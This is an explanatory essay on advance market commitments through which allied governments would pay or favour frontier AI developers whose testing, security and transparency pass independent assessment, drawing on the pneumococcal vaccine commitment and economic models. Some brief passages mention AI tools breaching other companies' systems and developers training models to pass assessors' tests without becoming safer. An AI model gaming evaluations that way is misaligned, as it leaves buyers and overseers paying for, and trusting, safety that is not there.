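# Advance market commitments as a way for allied governments to reward safer frontier AI developers

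## What an advance market commitment is and what one for safer AI would promise

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise, made before suppliers invest, to buy or subsidise a product that meets stated criteria. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer. In 2007, a group of governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the first AMC, for a pneumococcal vaccine suited to poor countries. In 2022, several companies set up Frontier, which makes a similar promise to firms that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Under the proposal for AI, allied governments would jointly promise part of their future AI spending to developers that meet criteria on testing, security and transparency.

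### Push and pull funding

Push funding is money a sponsor pays in advance for effort. Arnesen and Glennerster, in *Market Shaping to Combat Climate Change*, count research grants, equity stakes, research tax credits and national laboratories as push funding. The weakness of push funding is that the sponsor has to choose whom to fund, while the applicants know far more about their own prospects. In one of the paper's examples, a government has $500 million for demonstration plants that make near-zero-carbon cement. Every applicant has a reason to exaggerate the merits of its process, and officials have no easy way to tell which processes are good.

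Pull funding is money that a sponsor pays only when someone delivers a stated result. Companies that privately rate their chances as low stay away, and if everyone fails the sponsor keeps its money. But suppliers carry the risk and must finance the work until they are paid. Delaney points out in *AI safety prizes* that some would-be innovators are too poor or too cautious to work on those terms. This is less of a problem for companies that already raise billions to train models.

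A prize is the simplest kind of pull funding. The sponsor publishes criteria and pays a fixed sum to whoever meets them first. A prize can fail when the criteria leave something out. Arnesen and Glennerster imagine a prize for low-carbon cement that specifies emissions, cost and performance. The winning cement meets all three criteria but sets so slowly that builders will not use it. Snyder (2021), an economist at Dartmouth, has the same worry about prizes for products meant for poor countries, where a winner can meet the specification without providing what people need.

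In an advance market commitment (AMC), the sponsor tops up the price the user pays for each unit sold, up to a quantity fixed in advance. A supplier whose product nobody wants therefore earns nothing, even if the product passes every test. In return for the top-up, the supplier usually accepts a cap on what it may charge later. According to the World Bank, donors to the vaccine AMC guaranteed the price, and companies signed a legally binding commitment to supply vaccines at a price developing countries could afford.

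An offtake agreement is a contract to buy future output at an agreed price if and when the supplier delivers it. Frontier signs offtakes of roughly $10 million to $50 million with individual carbon-removal companies, which can show them to a bank as proof that they have a customer. An AMC gives a lender less assurance, because it is an open offer and a rival may collect the money first. In practice, the distinction is not always clear. In Works in Progress' *How to start an advance market commitment* (2024), one of the people who launched Frontier recalls that an economist who had helped develop the concept asked during the planning whether Frontier was an AMC at all, since it would buy expensive early tons rather than the cheap final product.

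An ordinary procurement condition is a requirement attached to something the government was going to buy anyway, such as a rule that a software supplier store its data in the country. It adds no new money and does not commit the government to future purchases. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2024), a Washington think tank, treats procurement standards, offtake agreements and AMCs as separate tools in its guide to supporting demand for clean energy. For AI, the most important difference is that under an AMC a developer knows years in advance what requirements it must meet and how much money depends on meeting them, whereas it may learn of a procurement condition only when the tender opens.

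### From published criteria to payment

Levine's *Advance Market Commitments* divides an AMC into four elements: guaranteed funding, a product specification, a means of deciding who is eligible, and set prices for the start and end of the buying period. Sponsors first publish the criteria, which is hard when the product is years away, because criteria that are too loose let poor products collect the money and criteria that are too strict deter suppliers. The sponsors then legally commit the money. Levine notes that many governments, including the United States, cannot do this without special legislation.

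Suppliers invest only after that. The legal force of the promise matters most at this point because of hold-up, the loss a supplier expects when buyers can bargain the price down after it has invested. Arnesen and Glennerster give the example of a company that invents heat-tolerant sorghum. When a heat wave ruins harvests across sub-Saharan Africa, governments press the company to sell the seed at cost or give it away, and the company can't recover what it spent on research. A company that expects this won't do the research in the first place.

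Next, an independent body checks the product. Vaccine sponsors could rely on drug regulators for this, but Levine writes that sponsors in most other fields would have to create the process themselves. Payment comes last, after delivery, at a high price for the first units and a lower "tail price" once the fund has run out.

### What governments would promise AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under the proposal, several governments agree on one set of criteria and make a binding commitment to spend a stated sum, or a stated share of their AI budgets, over a set number of years. Any frontier AI developer may apply. A third-party assessor, independent of both developer and buyer, then examines the developer's pre-deployment evaluation (testing a model for dangerous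 abilities or failures before release), its security, especially against theft of the model, and its transparency about what the tests found. A developer that passes becomes a qualifying developer.

Governments could reward safer development either by paying qualifying developers more or by refusing to buy from the others. These two approaches would have quite different effects.

Refusal works through an eligibility floor, a pass-or-fail condition that a supplier must meet to win a contract. The UK's *Procurement Act 2023* (2023) calls this a "condition of participation". According to the UK government's *Guidance on Conditions of Participation* (2024), a supplier that fails one such condition cannot win the contract even if it meets all the others.

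A government can pay more through a top-up on each sale or through a scoring advantage, which gives a supplier extra credit in the comparison of bids for meeting an optional condition. Suppose a ministry marks bids out of 100 and reserves 10 points for developers that hold the certificate. A certified developer that scores 71 on everything else gets 81 in total. It would beat an uncertified developer that scores 78 but lose to one that scores 85. The ministry accepts a higher price or lower quality in return for safety, but only up to the value of those 10 points.

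The choice between a floor and scored criteria has legal consequences. Under the British Act, a condition of participation may concern only a supplier's legal and financial capacity, or its technical ability, to perform the contract, so a floor that covered how a developer guards models it never sells to the government would be hard to defend. Scored award criteria must relate to the subject matter of the contract, which includes how the supplier produces the goods or services. Credit for how a developer tested the model on offer therefore looks easier to justify.

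European renewable-energy auctions already combine floors, or minimum requirements, with extra points. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1176* (2025), every bidder must meet a cybersecurity floor in the auctions covered, which must make up at least 30 percent of the volume a member state auctions each year, or six gigawatts. For "resilience", meaning less dependence on a single foreign country, the authorities may choose between a floor and extra points. They are to consider how dependent the EU is, whether other sources exist, and how a floor would affect supply. Much the same considerations apply to AI, where a floor that only two developers would meet leaves the buyer with very little competition.

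*Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions* (Athey, Coey and Levin, 2013) estimated the effect of excluding large firms from US Forest Service timber sales, some of which admit only small businesses. Closing a sale to large firms cut its efficiency (roughly, the total value it created) by an estimated 17 percent and its revenue by about 5 percent. The paper also estimated that if everyone had been allowed to bid and small firms had received a 6 percent subsidy, small firms would have won as much timber as under the closed sales, with prices 4 percent higher and overall efficiency 2 percent higher.

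Excluding AI developers could cause larger or smaller losses than excluding large timber firms did. The timber losses stayed as low as they did because more small firms bid once the large ones were gone. Without that response, Athey and colleagues put the losses at 28 percent of efficiency and 30 percent of revenue. Hardly any company could replace an excluded frontier AI developer. But unlike a large mill, which cannot become small, an AI developer can choose to qualify, and if the threat of exclusion persuades it to, the government loses no bidder.

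### The bodies that test AI models

Several governments already have public institutes that test AI models or work on methods for testing them. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which since June 2025 has been responsible for developing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. Both belong to an international network whose other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore (UK AISI, 2026). NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* sets out the network's shared practices and open questions. Certifying companies would take more than agreeing on how to run tests, but these ten members are the obvious candidates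 to supply the buyers and testers for a joint commitment.

*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, Reuters, August 2026) reported that the American government had settled the details of voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking abilities. The White House then did not publish the framework, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Secrecy may be defensible for a security test, but an AMC's criteria must be public because suppliers have to read them before they invest.

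### Why developers may supply too little safety

The economic case for paying developers to be careful rests on externalities, which are harms or benefits to people outside a transaction. Arnesen and Glennerster describe a clean cement that costs slightly more than the ordinary kind. The buyer pays the whole premium but the whole world shares the benefit, so private buyers choose ordinary cement and companies have little reason to develop the clean kind. AI safety partly shares this problem. Rozen reports that days before the American tests were final, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools breached other companies' systems. The victims of such a breach may not be the developer's customers, and the model's price does not reflect their loss.

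Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, express a firm's view of an AI investment as a formula:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value of the investment, E(X) is the return the firm expects, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns, and λ is how strongly the firm dislikes risk. The formula counts only the firm's own money, so harm to outsiders affects RAV only when something turns it into a cost for the firm, such as a lawsuit, an insurance premium or a lost sale. Tomei and colleagues name procurement as one of four market mechanisms that could do this, along with insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence.

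The shortfall probably varies by type of safety. Tomei and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about AI risk keeps large companies from adopting AI, which suggests that private customers will pay for some kinds of safety, such as reliability and protection of their own data, without government help. The shortfall should be largest where the harm falls on people other than the customer, for instance when thieves copy a model or a user harms a third party with one. Public money would do the most good in those cases.

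Allied governments have reason to act jointly because a country that pays extra for safer models on its own bears the full premium but shares the benefit with its neighbours. Arnesen and Glennerster similarly argue that a carbon price based only on domestic damage is too low, because a country often suffers only a small fraction of the global damage from its emissions.

Even so, the AI proposal is an unusual AMC. The *Works in Progress* essay gives three tests of whether an AMC suits a problem. The first is whether doubt about demand holds suppliers back. AI models already have plenty of buyers, and only the additional safety lacks one. The second is whether sponsors can describe the product without knowing who will make it. The likely suppliers of safer AI are a handful of known companies, and the essay recommends individual contracts as much simpler when both the supplier and the product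 are known. The third is whether suppliers need a further incentive after the invention exists. AI developers do, perhaps for too long, because a carefully tested model and a carelessly tested one can look the same to the official who uses them, and the cost of testing returns with every release. Arnesen and Glennerster warn that a green product might need a subsidy indefinitely if it costs more to make than its dirty rival but sells as identical. The AI version is therefore closer to a long-term purchasing rule backed by committed money than to the vaccine AMC.

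### What has to hold for the promise to work

A developer that cares only about profit will qualify if

p · m · S > C

where S is its incremental purchases, the sales it gains by qualifying beyond what it would have sold to the same governments anyway. The margin on those sales is m, p is the chance that the governments keep their word, and C is the full cost of qualifying, including income lost to a later release. With invented figures of $2 billion for S, 40 percent for m and one half for p, the left side comes to $400 million. The proposal depends on five links, and weakness in one is hard to make up elsewhere.

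1. There has to be enough money. Arnesen and Glennerster doubt that a $10 million order for clean cement would bring about a single new plant, when a plant can cost $1 billion. If anyone claimed the money, it would probably be firms that were going to cut emissions regardless. The opposite mistake is possible too: the Center for Global Development's *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be?* warns that an oversized incentive wastes scarce funds.

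2. The buyers have to be credible. A developer cannot recover what it has spent on testing and security if a new government cancels the programme, and with several governments there are several elections to survive.

3. The criteria have to be measurable. The British Act asks for award criteria that are "sufficiently clear, measurable and specific". Delaney thinks an AMC could work for devices that restrict a data centre to running AI models and prevent it from training new ones, because engineers can specify such a device in detail. He is pessimistic about writing a comparable specification for alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

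4. The criteria have to stay current. Developers release new models within months, and a test that separated careful companies from careless ones last year may separate nobody now. Yet each revision reopens the bargain on which suppliers relied when they invested. British buyers may refine award criteria during a flexible tender only if the tender documents provide for it, and only before they invite final bids.

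5. Suppliers have to prefer compliance to the alternatives. A frontier AI developer can sell to private customers, or to governments outside the agreement, and leave the bound money unclaimed. It can also train its models to pass the assessor's tests without making them any safer, in which case the governments pay in full for very little.

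## What economic models say about when advance commitments work

### How a price fixed beforehand solves hold-up

Suppose a firm could spend 100 to develop a product worth 300 to a government, which is the only likely buyer. Assume the product costs nothing to make once developed. The two sides have not agreed on a price, so they will bargain after the firm has spent its money. By then the 100 is gone whether or not there is a deal, so the government has no reason to take it into account. If the firm expects to get 30 percent of the product's value, or 90, it would expect to lose 10, so it doesn't invest. The government then goes without a product it would gladly have paid 150 for.

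Suppose the government promises 120 before the firm invests. The firm earns 20, and the government gets a product worth 300 for 120. Any price between 100 and 300 would leave both sides better off than having no product. But once the product exists, the government would rather bargain again and pay 90, and the firm knows this. If p is the chance that the government keeps its word, the firm expects to receive 120p + 90(1 − p), which is more than 100 only if p is above one third. At a promised price of 105, p would have to be above two thirds, so a government that firms trust less has to promise a higher price.

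Kremer, Levin and Snyder turned this reasoning into the first formal model of an AMC in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020; journal version 2022). All three had advised on the design of the pneumococcal commitment, so they were partly judging their own work. Their model has a firm, a poor country that cannot pay for a vaccine, and a donor that cares about the country's health. The donor sets the terms of the AMC, and the firm then decides how much to spend on research and factories. The donor and the firm bargain only after the firm has made these investments, and the firm gets a share b of the deal's value.

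In the example above, the firm either invested or did not. A vaccine company can also build a factory that is too small, and in the model it does. It adds capacity until one more dose is worth only

c + k/b

to the donor, where c is the cost of producing the dose and k is the cost of the capacity to produce it. A donor that owned the factory would keep building until the value of another dose fell to c + k. The firm stops earlier because it pays for all of the capacity but keeps only the share b of what the capacity brings in.

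An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the donor values the first dose at $10, and each extra million doses a year lowers the value of another dose by $1. Production costs $1 a dose and capacity costs $1.50 a dose. A donor that owned the factory would stop adding capacity when another dose was worth $2.50, at 7.5 million doses a year. A firm with a 30 percent share would stop when another dose was worth $6, at 4 million.

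### Why a top-up on each sale can fail

Kremer and colleagues show that, in their model, a fund that tops up the price of each dose until the money runs out does not increase the capacity a monopolist builds. For example, an $80 million fund might add $2 to the price of each dose. Leaving interest aside, a firm that makes 8 million doses a year would receive the full $80 million in five years, and a firm that makes 4 million would receive it in ten. The slower firm loses nothing by waiting, because the model assumes that unspent money earns interest in the fund at the same rate the firm could have earned elsewhere. The fund therefore gives the firm no reason to build a bigger factory. The result also holds for several competing firms, provided they would use all their capacity without an AMC.

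This result depends heavily on the interest assumption. If the interest went to an outside bank, delay would cost the firm something and a top-up would encourage some extra capacity. A permanent top-up would help too, but few governments could promise one.

Kremer and colleagues propose tying the money to capacity. The donor names a target quantity, and a firm that supplies half the target can collect at most half the fund, so doubling its capacity doubles what it can collect. The expert group that included the three economists recommended this change for the pneumococcal commitment. In the invented example, the best such contract for the donor raises capacity from 4 million doses to about 5.8 million.

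An all-or-nothing contract, which pays only if the firm supplies a stated quantity, does better still. In the same example, it gets the full 7.5 million doses and costs the donor the equivalent of $6.1 million a year in subsidy rather than $10.2 million. It is cheaper because the donor pays just enough to make the firm accept, with no separate reward for each dose.

The donor has to know the firm's costs to work out what "just enough" is. Kremer and colleagues recall that their expert group interviewed people in the industry, consultants and its own experts, and still struggled to narrow the range of plausible production costs. When the donor is unsure, a low-cost firm can pose as a high-cost one and keep the difference. The donor can shrink this windfall only by asking high-cost firms for less than the ideal quantity. If it accepts the windfall, critics will later call the programme a giveaway,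 as some did with the pneumococcal commitment. Governments would have the same problem with AI developers, which know far better than any ministry what extra testing and security cost.

The model also assumes that the fund sits in escrow, where the donor cannot use it for anything else. If the donor could spend the money elsewhere, it would count each top-up as a cost when bargaining over the rest of the price, and the AMC would give the firm no extra reason to invest. An ordinary ministry budget is closer to this second case, since next year's minister can usually move the money.

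### Close and distant targets

Capacity mattered so much for the pneumococcal vaccine because it was a close target. Similar vaccines were already in late-stage trials, and poor countries lacked a factory big enough to supply them. With a distant target, the firm first has to decide whether to do the research. Kremer and colleagues find that the size of the fund then matters more than how it pays out. The plain top-up that did nothing for capacity can be enough to get research started, but the fund may have to be large. If the research costs $30 million more than the firm expects to earn back, and the firm keeps 30 percent of the fund after bargaining, the fund has to hold $100 million.

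Distant targets are also harder to describe, so a firm may produce something useless that technically meets the specification. In the model, the donor can't be relied on to reject it. The money is in escrow and can only be released through a trade, so the donor and the firm both gain by trading the useless product and splitting the fund. The solution is to make the recipient country pay a small part of the price. Kremer and colleagues call this co-payment a "kill switch", because a country will not pay even a few cents for a vaccine that does nothing.

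A distant target can cost the donor less than a close one, even though the donor must also pay for research. Early on, neither side knows what production will cost, so the firm cannot exploit private knowledge of its costs. But *Advance Market Commitments: Insights from Theory and Experience* (2020), a shorter paper by the same three economists, points out that researchers usually know more than the funder about whether a distant idea will work. The paper also warns that politics favours close targets, because firms with a product almost ready have more reason to lobby. These firms may push for specifications that fit their own approach and exclude their rivals'. Governments should expect similar lobbying from frontier AI developers, since there are only a handful and each has its own testing methods.

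The criteria for AI would probably cover both kinds of target. Developers already test models before release and guard them against theft, so testing and security are close targets, and governments would mainly be paying for more of them. A plain top-up would again be weak here, because a developer could get one model certified, sell it to governments for years and collect the whole fund while treating its other models as before. The nearest equivalent of tying payment to capacity would be to base a developer's share of the money on how much of its work meets the criteria. Governments could, for instance, measure the proportion of its models that pass, including those it uses only internally.

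A reliable way to show that a model does what people intend would be a distant target. The kill switch, which requires buyers to pay part of the price from their own budgets so that they reject poor products, would be less useful here than it is for vaccines. A ministry would reject a model that was bad at its job, but not one with a dangerous flaw that its staff never see.

### Paying too little and paying too much

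Kremer, Levin and Snyder think sponsors should err on the side of generosity. Their shorter paper compares the $3.50 a dose that firms received in the pneumococcal programme with a hypothetical price of $2. The lower price would save $1.50 a dose, but firms might refuse it, leaving children without the vaccine.

The calculation starts from an estimate that each dose saves 0.063 years of healthy life. If the donor's next-best health programme would save one such year for $1,638, the average income per person in the eligible countries, the dose is worth about $103. At the lower price, the donor's total cost, including delivery and a further subsidy, would be $3.55, so the donor would risk losing nearly $100 of net benefit per dose to save $1.50. The lower price is worth trying only if the chance that firms refuse is below 1.5 percent. If the next-best programme could save a year for $150, the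 threshold rises to 25.4 percent.

That range is wide because the result depends heavily on what else the money could do. There is also no agreed figure for how much harm a government prevents when one more developer qualifies. The vaccine calculation assumes, too, that the price decides whether firms take part. A developer that would have met the criteria anyway will still meet them if the offer is low, so any money it receives is wasted. The case for a generous offer is therefore strongest for developers that are undecided, and governments will have trouble identifying them.

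### What changes when the product already sells

Poor countries had almost no money to spend on a new pneumococcal vaccine, so without donors the firms would have earned little there. But frontier AI developers already have plenty of customers. In Kremer and colleagues' model, hold-up shrinks as the firm's bargaining share rises and disappears when the firm can keep the full value of what it makes. In the model, a developer with many private customers is close to keeping that full value.

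Hold-up remains a problem for safety work that private customers don't pay for. For example, once a developer has rebuilt its data centres to resist theft by foreign intelligence services, allied governments benefit whether or not they pay a premium. The risk is greatest for costs the developer cannot recover. It is lower for testing that the developer pays for with each release, because the developer can stop testing when governments stop paying.

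The earlier rule for when a developer will comply, p · m · S > C, treats qualifying as certain and all the money as arriving at once. A developer may spend the money and still fail the assessment, so a fuller rule also includes q, the chance of qualifying. Money that arrives later is worth less, so the rule takes each year separately and divides its figure by (1 + r)^t, where r is the developer's discount rate. S_t stands for the incremental purchases in year t, and p_t for the chance that the governments are still keeping their word by then. Adding up the years, a developer that cares only about profit complies if

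Σ q · p_t · m · S_t / (1 + r)^t > C

where m is the margin, as before, and C is the full cost of compliance in today's money.

Suppose, using invented figures, that governments offer $2 billion of incremental purchases, spread evenly over four years. The developer's margin is 40 percent, its chance of qualifying is 80 percent, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that the programme ends for good. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the promise is worth about $397 million to the developer, roughly a fifth of the $2 billion. If the governments bought everything in the first year, it would be worth about $524 million. But they would then have nothing left to offer when the developer released its next model, which would make later criteria harder to enforce.

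S_t is the easiest number to get wrong. If the developer would have sold the same governments $1.6 billion of the $2 billion anyway, only $400 million is incremental, and the value of the promise falls from $397 million to about $79 million, even though the announced amount is the same. Kremer and colleagues make a similar point about donors, who may pay into an AMC with money they would otherwise have spent on the same vaccine.

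An eligibility floor gives developers a much stronger incentive without any more government spending. If governments refuse to buy from developers that don't qualify, a developer's existing government sales are also at stake, so the whole $2 billion counts as incremental. But the developer has to believe that governments would give up its models, and it may doubt this if officials depend on one of them every day.

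### Rewarding only what an assessor can measure

So far this section has treated compliance as a single thing that a developer either does or doesn't do. In practice, the criteria would cover the parts of safety that an assessor can measure, and paying for those may affect the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure only some of an employee's duties. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Similarly, factory workers paid per item can raise their pay by letting quality slip or mistreating the machines.

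The analysis mostly concerns duties that compete for the same attention. For example, a safety team might spend 50 hours a week on the tests an assessor will run and 50 hours looking for failures nobody has thought of yet. If the company's government sales depend on the tests, every hour the team moves to them earns money, and nobody measures what is lost by searching less. The team might end up spending 90 hours on the tests and 10 on the search. The developer's test results improve, but its models may be less safe, depending on what the team would have found in the other 40 hours.

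Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure some duties well. In general, the harder it is to measure the competing duties, the weaker the bonus for the measurable ones should be. This is a reason to keep an AMC's premium modest when its criteria capture only a small part of safety.

However, a fixed wage makes sense only if people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The multitask argument is therefore strongest against paying a developer that already does a lot of safety work nobody can score, because the payment could draw effort away from that work, and weak for a developer that does almost none. Unlike a teacher, a company can also hire, so paying for tests may increase its total safety work if it can find more qualified people. A shortage of specialists would bring back the trade-off. Some work, such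 as building better tools for examining what a model does, helps with both duties.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured duties to one worker and the rest to another, and offer strong bonuses only to the first. Governments could similarly use the AMC for security and standard tests, and use push funding for open-ended safety research. This would work best if different teams, or different organisations, did the two kinds of work. If the same 100-hour team did both, a grant would not stop it from moving its hours to the tests.

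### When money for developers makes AI less safe

Governments could also subsidise the inputs to safety work when they can't measure its results. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention Greenwald and Stiglitz's idea of subsidising home fire extinguishers because people with fire insurance have too little reason to prevent fires. For AI, an obvious input to subsidise is computing power, but a developer can use the same chips to make its models safer or more capable.

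Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled this choice. Several developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance, according to two equations:

performance = B · (computing power spent on performance)^β

safety = A · (computing power spent on safety)^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly results grow with computing power. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as a system gets more capable. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

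Cheaper computing power for everyone makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both one half, that threshold is 1. If θ is 2 and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its safety score falls by about 29 percent, because the extra safety work doesn't fully offset the difficulty added by the gain in performance. If θ is one half, the same doubling raises the score by about 19 percent.

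A subsidy for a single developer has less predictable effects. If it is big enough, rivals can't compete, and the favoured developer can stop racing and spend heavily on safety. The chance of avoiding disaster then approaches 100 percent. But when the subsidy is smaller, increasing it can raise the chance of disaster before lowering it. This result also depends on the prize being a fixed size. A developer that earned more from a more capable system, whether or not it had rivals, would have a reason to keep increasing capability.

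Favouring the more careful developer does not always help either. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve. Subsidising that developer rather than its rival is reliably better only if the two disagree widely about how expensive safety is and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When they disagree a little, the subsidy often does harm. In another version of the model, the careful developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its reckless rival does. Subsidising the rival is then often better, because the rival would neglect safety to keep up with a subsidised competitor but is under less pressure to do so when it receives the subsidy itself.

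These results are less solid than Kremer and colleagues' theorems. Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations by hand, so they computed the outcome for many combinations of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held in all of them. They mostly considered two developers and did not let anyone enter or leave the race. Most of the conclusions depend on θ, which nobody has measured for frontier AI.

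The biggest difference from an AMC is that a developer in the model gets its subsidy whether or not it is safe. Jensen and colleagues suggest that later research look at contracts that require a certain level of safety in return. Such a condition would rule out the worst case, in which a developer spends the whole subsidy on performance, but it would not remove the effect on rivals. A developer that earns several hundred million dollars from governments can buy more chips with the profit, and a competitor that has decided not to qualify may respond by testing less and releasing sooner. Governments could limit this by keeping the premium close to the cost of compliance, so that developers have little left after paying for safety work, though this goes against the vaccine economists' advice to be generous.

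### Paying the assessors

Under an AMC, governments would rely on third-party assessors, who have incentives of their own and must decide how much effort to make. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a system in which AI companies must submit to private regulators that the government pays. A regulator can spend money on good detection methods or save the money and detect nothing. Companies see the regulator's choice before they decide whether to develop their systems safely.

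Bova and colleagues compared two ways of paying a regulator. Under a bounty, the regulator gets paid only when it catches a company behaving unsafely. Under what they call vigilant incentives, the regulator gets paid unless the government discovers that it missed unsafe behaviour. In their main example, the payment is 1.2, and good methods cost the regulator 1 and catch an unsafe company 60 percent of the time.

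If companies behave safely only when they face a good regulator, then under the bounty a good regulator finds nothing to report, earns nothing and loses the 1 it spent. A careless regulator breaks even, so regulators become careless and companies become unsafe. With vigilant incentives, a good regulator collects 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2. A careless one misses the unsafe companies, has to return the payment and breaks even. Any payment above 1 makes good methods worthwhile.

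Vigilant incentives don't work when companies are unsafe regardless of who inspects them. Even a good regulator then misses so much unsafe behaviour that it expects to keep only 0.43 of its 1.2, and it gives up on good methods. Bova and colleagues regard this partly as an advantage, since it stops regulators from slowing companies down when inspection can't change their behaviour. A government regulator that is just as good at detection and never relaxes prevents more unsafe behaviour than the private regulators, but it also holds companies back in cases where, in the model, society would be better off letting them take the risk.

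The model assumes that regulators and companies learn by copying whoever is doing well, which may suit a market of 50 small firms better than one with a few large AI developers. It also leaves out bribery and less obvious ways companies can influence their inspectors. Bova and colleagues expect that, if companies paid for their own inspections, they would pay more to regulators they thought would be lenient.

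For an AMC, this suggests that governments should themselves pay the assessors, pay them the same whether a developer passes or fails, and take the money back if a serious problem later turns up that the assessor should have found. In the model, the government discovers everything the regulators missed, but a real government would need a public body with the staff and access to test frontier models itself. Hiring private assessors would therefore not spare governments the cost of building that expertise.

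## How the pneumococcal vaccine commitment was designed and what it achieved

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia, meningitis and blood infections. In 2007, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. A vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, but it was expensive and did not cover two of the three strains most common in Africa. By 2006, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Wyeth, a company Pfizer later bought, had vaccines in late-stage development that covered more strains. Nobody knew whether they would build enough factory capacity to supply poor countries as well as rich ones.

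### From a malaria proposal to a pneumococcal contract

Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster's book *Strong Medicine* (2004) proposed AMCs to encourage research on diseases that had no vaccine, such as malaria. The subsidy would go to a single company, which would agree in return to sell at close to the cost of production. A year later, a working group at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, published a detailed plan, *Making Markets for Vaccines*. It estimated that a convincing offer would need to be about $3 billion per disease.

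Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries, ran the programme that followed and paid consulting firms to evaluate it. The first evaluation, Dalberg's *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), points out that the 2005 plan recommended an open offer only for vaccines that did not exist yet. For vaccines close to sale, the plan advised donors to sign contracts directly with the known manufacturers, and gave pneumococcus as an example. The donors chose pneumococcus and made an open offer anyway, largely to test the AMC idea.

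Politics also shaped the choice of disease. Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, took up the proposal in 2005, and Italy's finance ministry recruited other donors. A committee of 13 experts had seven weeks to choose a disease in time for the 2006 G8 summit. Some people Dalberg interviewed thought the rush favoured diseases with late-stage vaccines, because they had the best data. In February 2007, Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion.

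The donors took two more years to settle the terms and launched the AMC in June 2009. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, bought the vaccine. The World Bank held the donors' money and put their pledges on its own balance sheet, so manufacturers had less reason to fear that one of the six donors would stop paying.

### Setting the criteria and checking them

A target product profile is a list of the requirements a product must meet to qualify. The pneumococcal profile had 13 requirements, including ones on which strains the vaccine covered, how strong an immune response it produced, and how the manufacturer packaged and labelled it. A vaccine had to cover strains 1, 5 and 14, which ruled out the older American product. WHO's vaccine advisers approved the profile in 2007. The independent assessment committee, a panel the donors created for the AMC, also approved it.

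Each vaccine then needed two approvals. WHO had to "prequalify" it, which is the agency's usual check on vaccines that UN bodies buy, and the committee had to confirm that it met the profile. Seven of the 13 requirements overlapped with prequalification, so they meant no extra work for companies. The committee had little to do and, when Dalberg reported in February 2013, had not met since August 2010.

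The committee could also adjust prices, for example for inflation, and settle disputes. Dalberg does not list rewriting the profile among the committee's powers. The committee and Gavi's board did change other terms after the launch. Gavi's revised rules on which countries it supported would have cut expected demand for the vaccine by a quarter, so the two bodies let countries that were losing Gavi's support keep buying on AMC terms.

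WHO tightened the requirements even though the profile stayed the same. GSK sold its vaccine in two-dose vials without preservative, which the profile allowed as long as health workers threw away opened vials at the end of each session. WHO officials worried that staff would keep the opened vials. Earlier multi-dose vaccines without preservative had been freeze-dried, so staff could easily tell them apart from vials with preservative. WHO asked GSK for a year-long survey in Kenya, and partly for this reason other countries got the vaccine nearly a year late. GSK complained that it had been discussing the vials with WHO since 2007 and had received no clear answer until 2009. Dalberg suggests that future AMCs give companies rulings on such questions before they invest. AI developers would probably need these early rulings even more, because their products change faster than vaccines.

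The profile had little effect on the first two vaccines, which were already in clinical trials when WHO's advisers approved it. It gave later manufacturers some guidance, but they could also copy the products already on sale. An executive at one later manufacturer told Dalberg that his company treated the profile as a minimum and tried to exceed it. Countries paid the same contribution for any qualifying vaccine, so they preferred one that covered more strains. Ministries that buy AI would be less able to reward a developer for exceeding the minimum, because they have no measure of a model's safety as simple as the number of strains a vaccine covers.

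Dalberg doubts that experts could have written such a detailed profile for a product further from market. Several companies were working on a different type of pneumococcal vaccine that might protect against nearly all strains. Scientists had not yet agreed on how to test whether it worked, so a profile could not have set precise requirements for it.

### How a manufacturer earned the money

Gavi expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply a share of those doses each year for ten years secured the same share of the $1.5 billion fund. Snyder, Begor and Berndt (2011), in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, give GSK's first contract as an example. GSK promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the expected need, which secured it $225 million.

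GSK received this money as a top-up of $3.50 a dose on a price of at most $3.50. At that rate, $225 million covers about 64 million doses, or 21 percent of the 300 million in the contract. GSK would earn up to $7.00 a dose for roughly the first two years and no more than $3.50 after that. At the maximum price, the whole contract was worth $1.275 billion, an average of $4.25 a dose.

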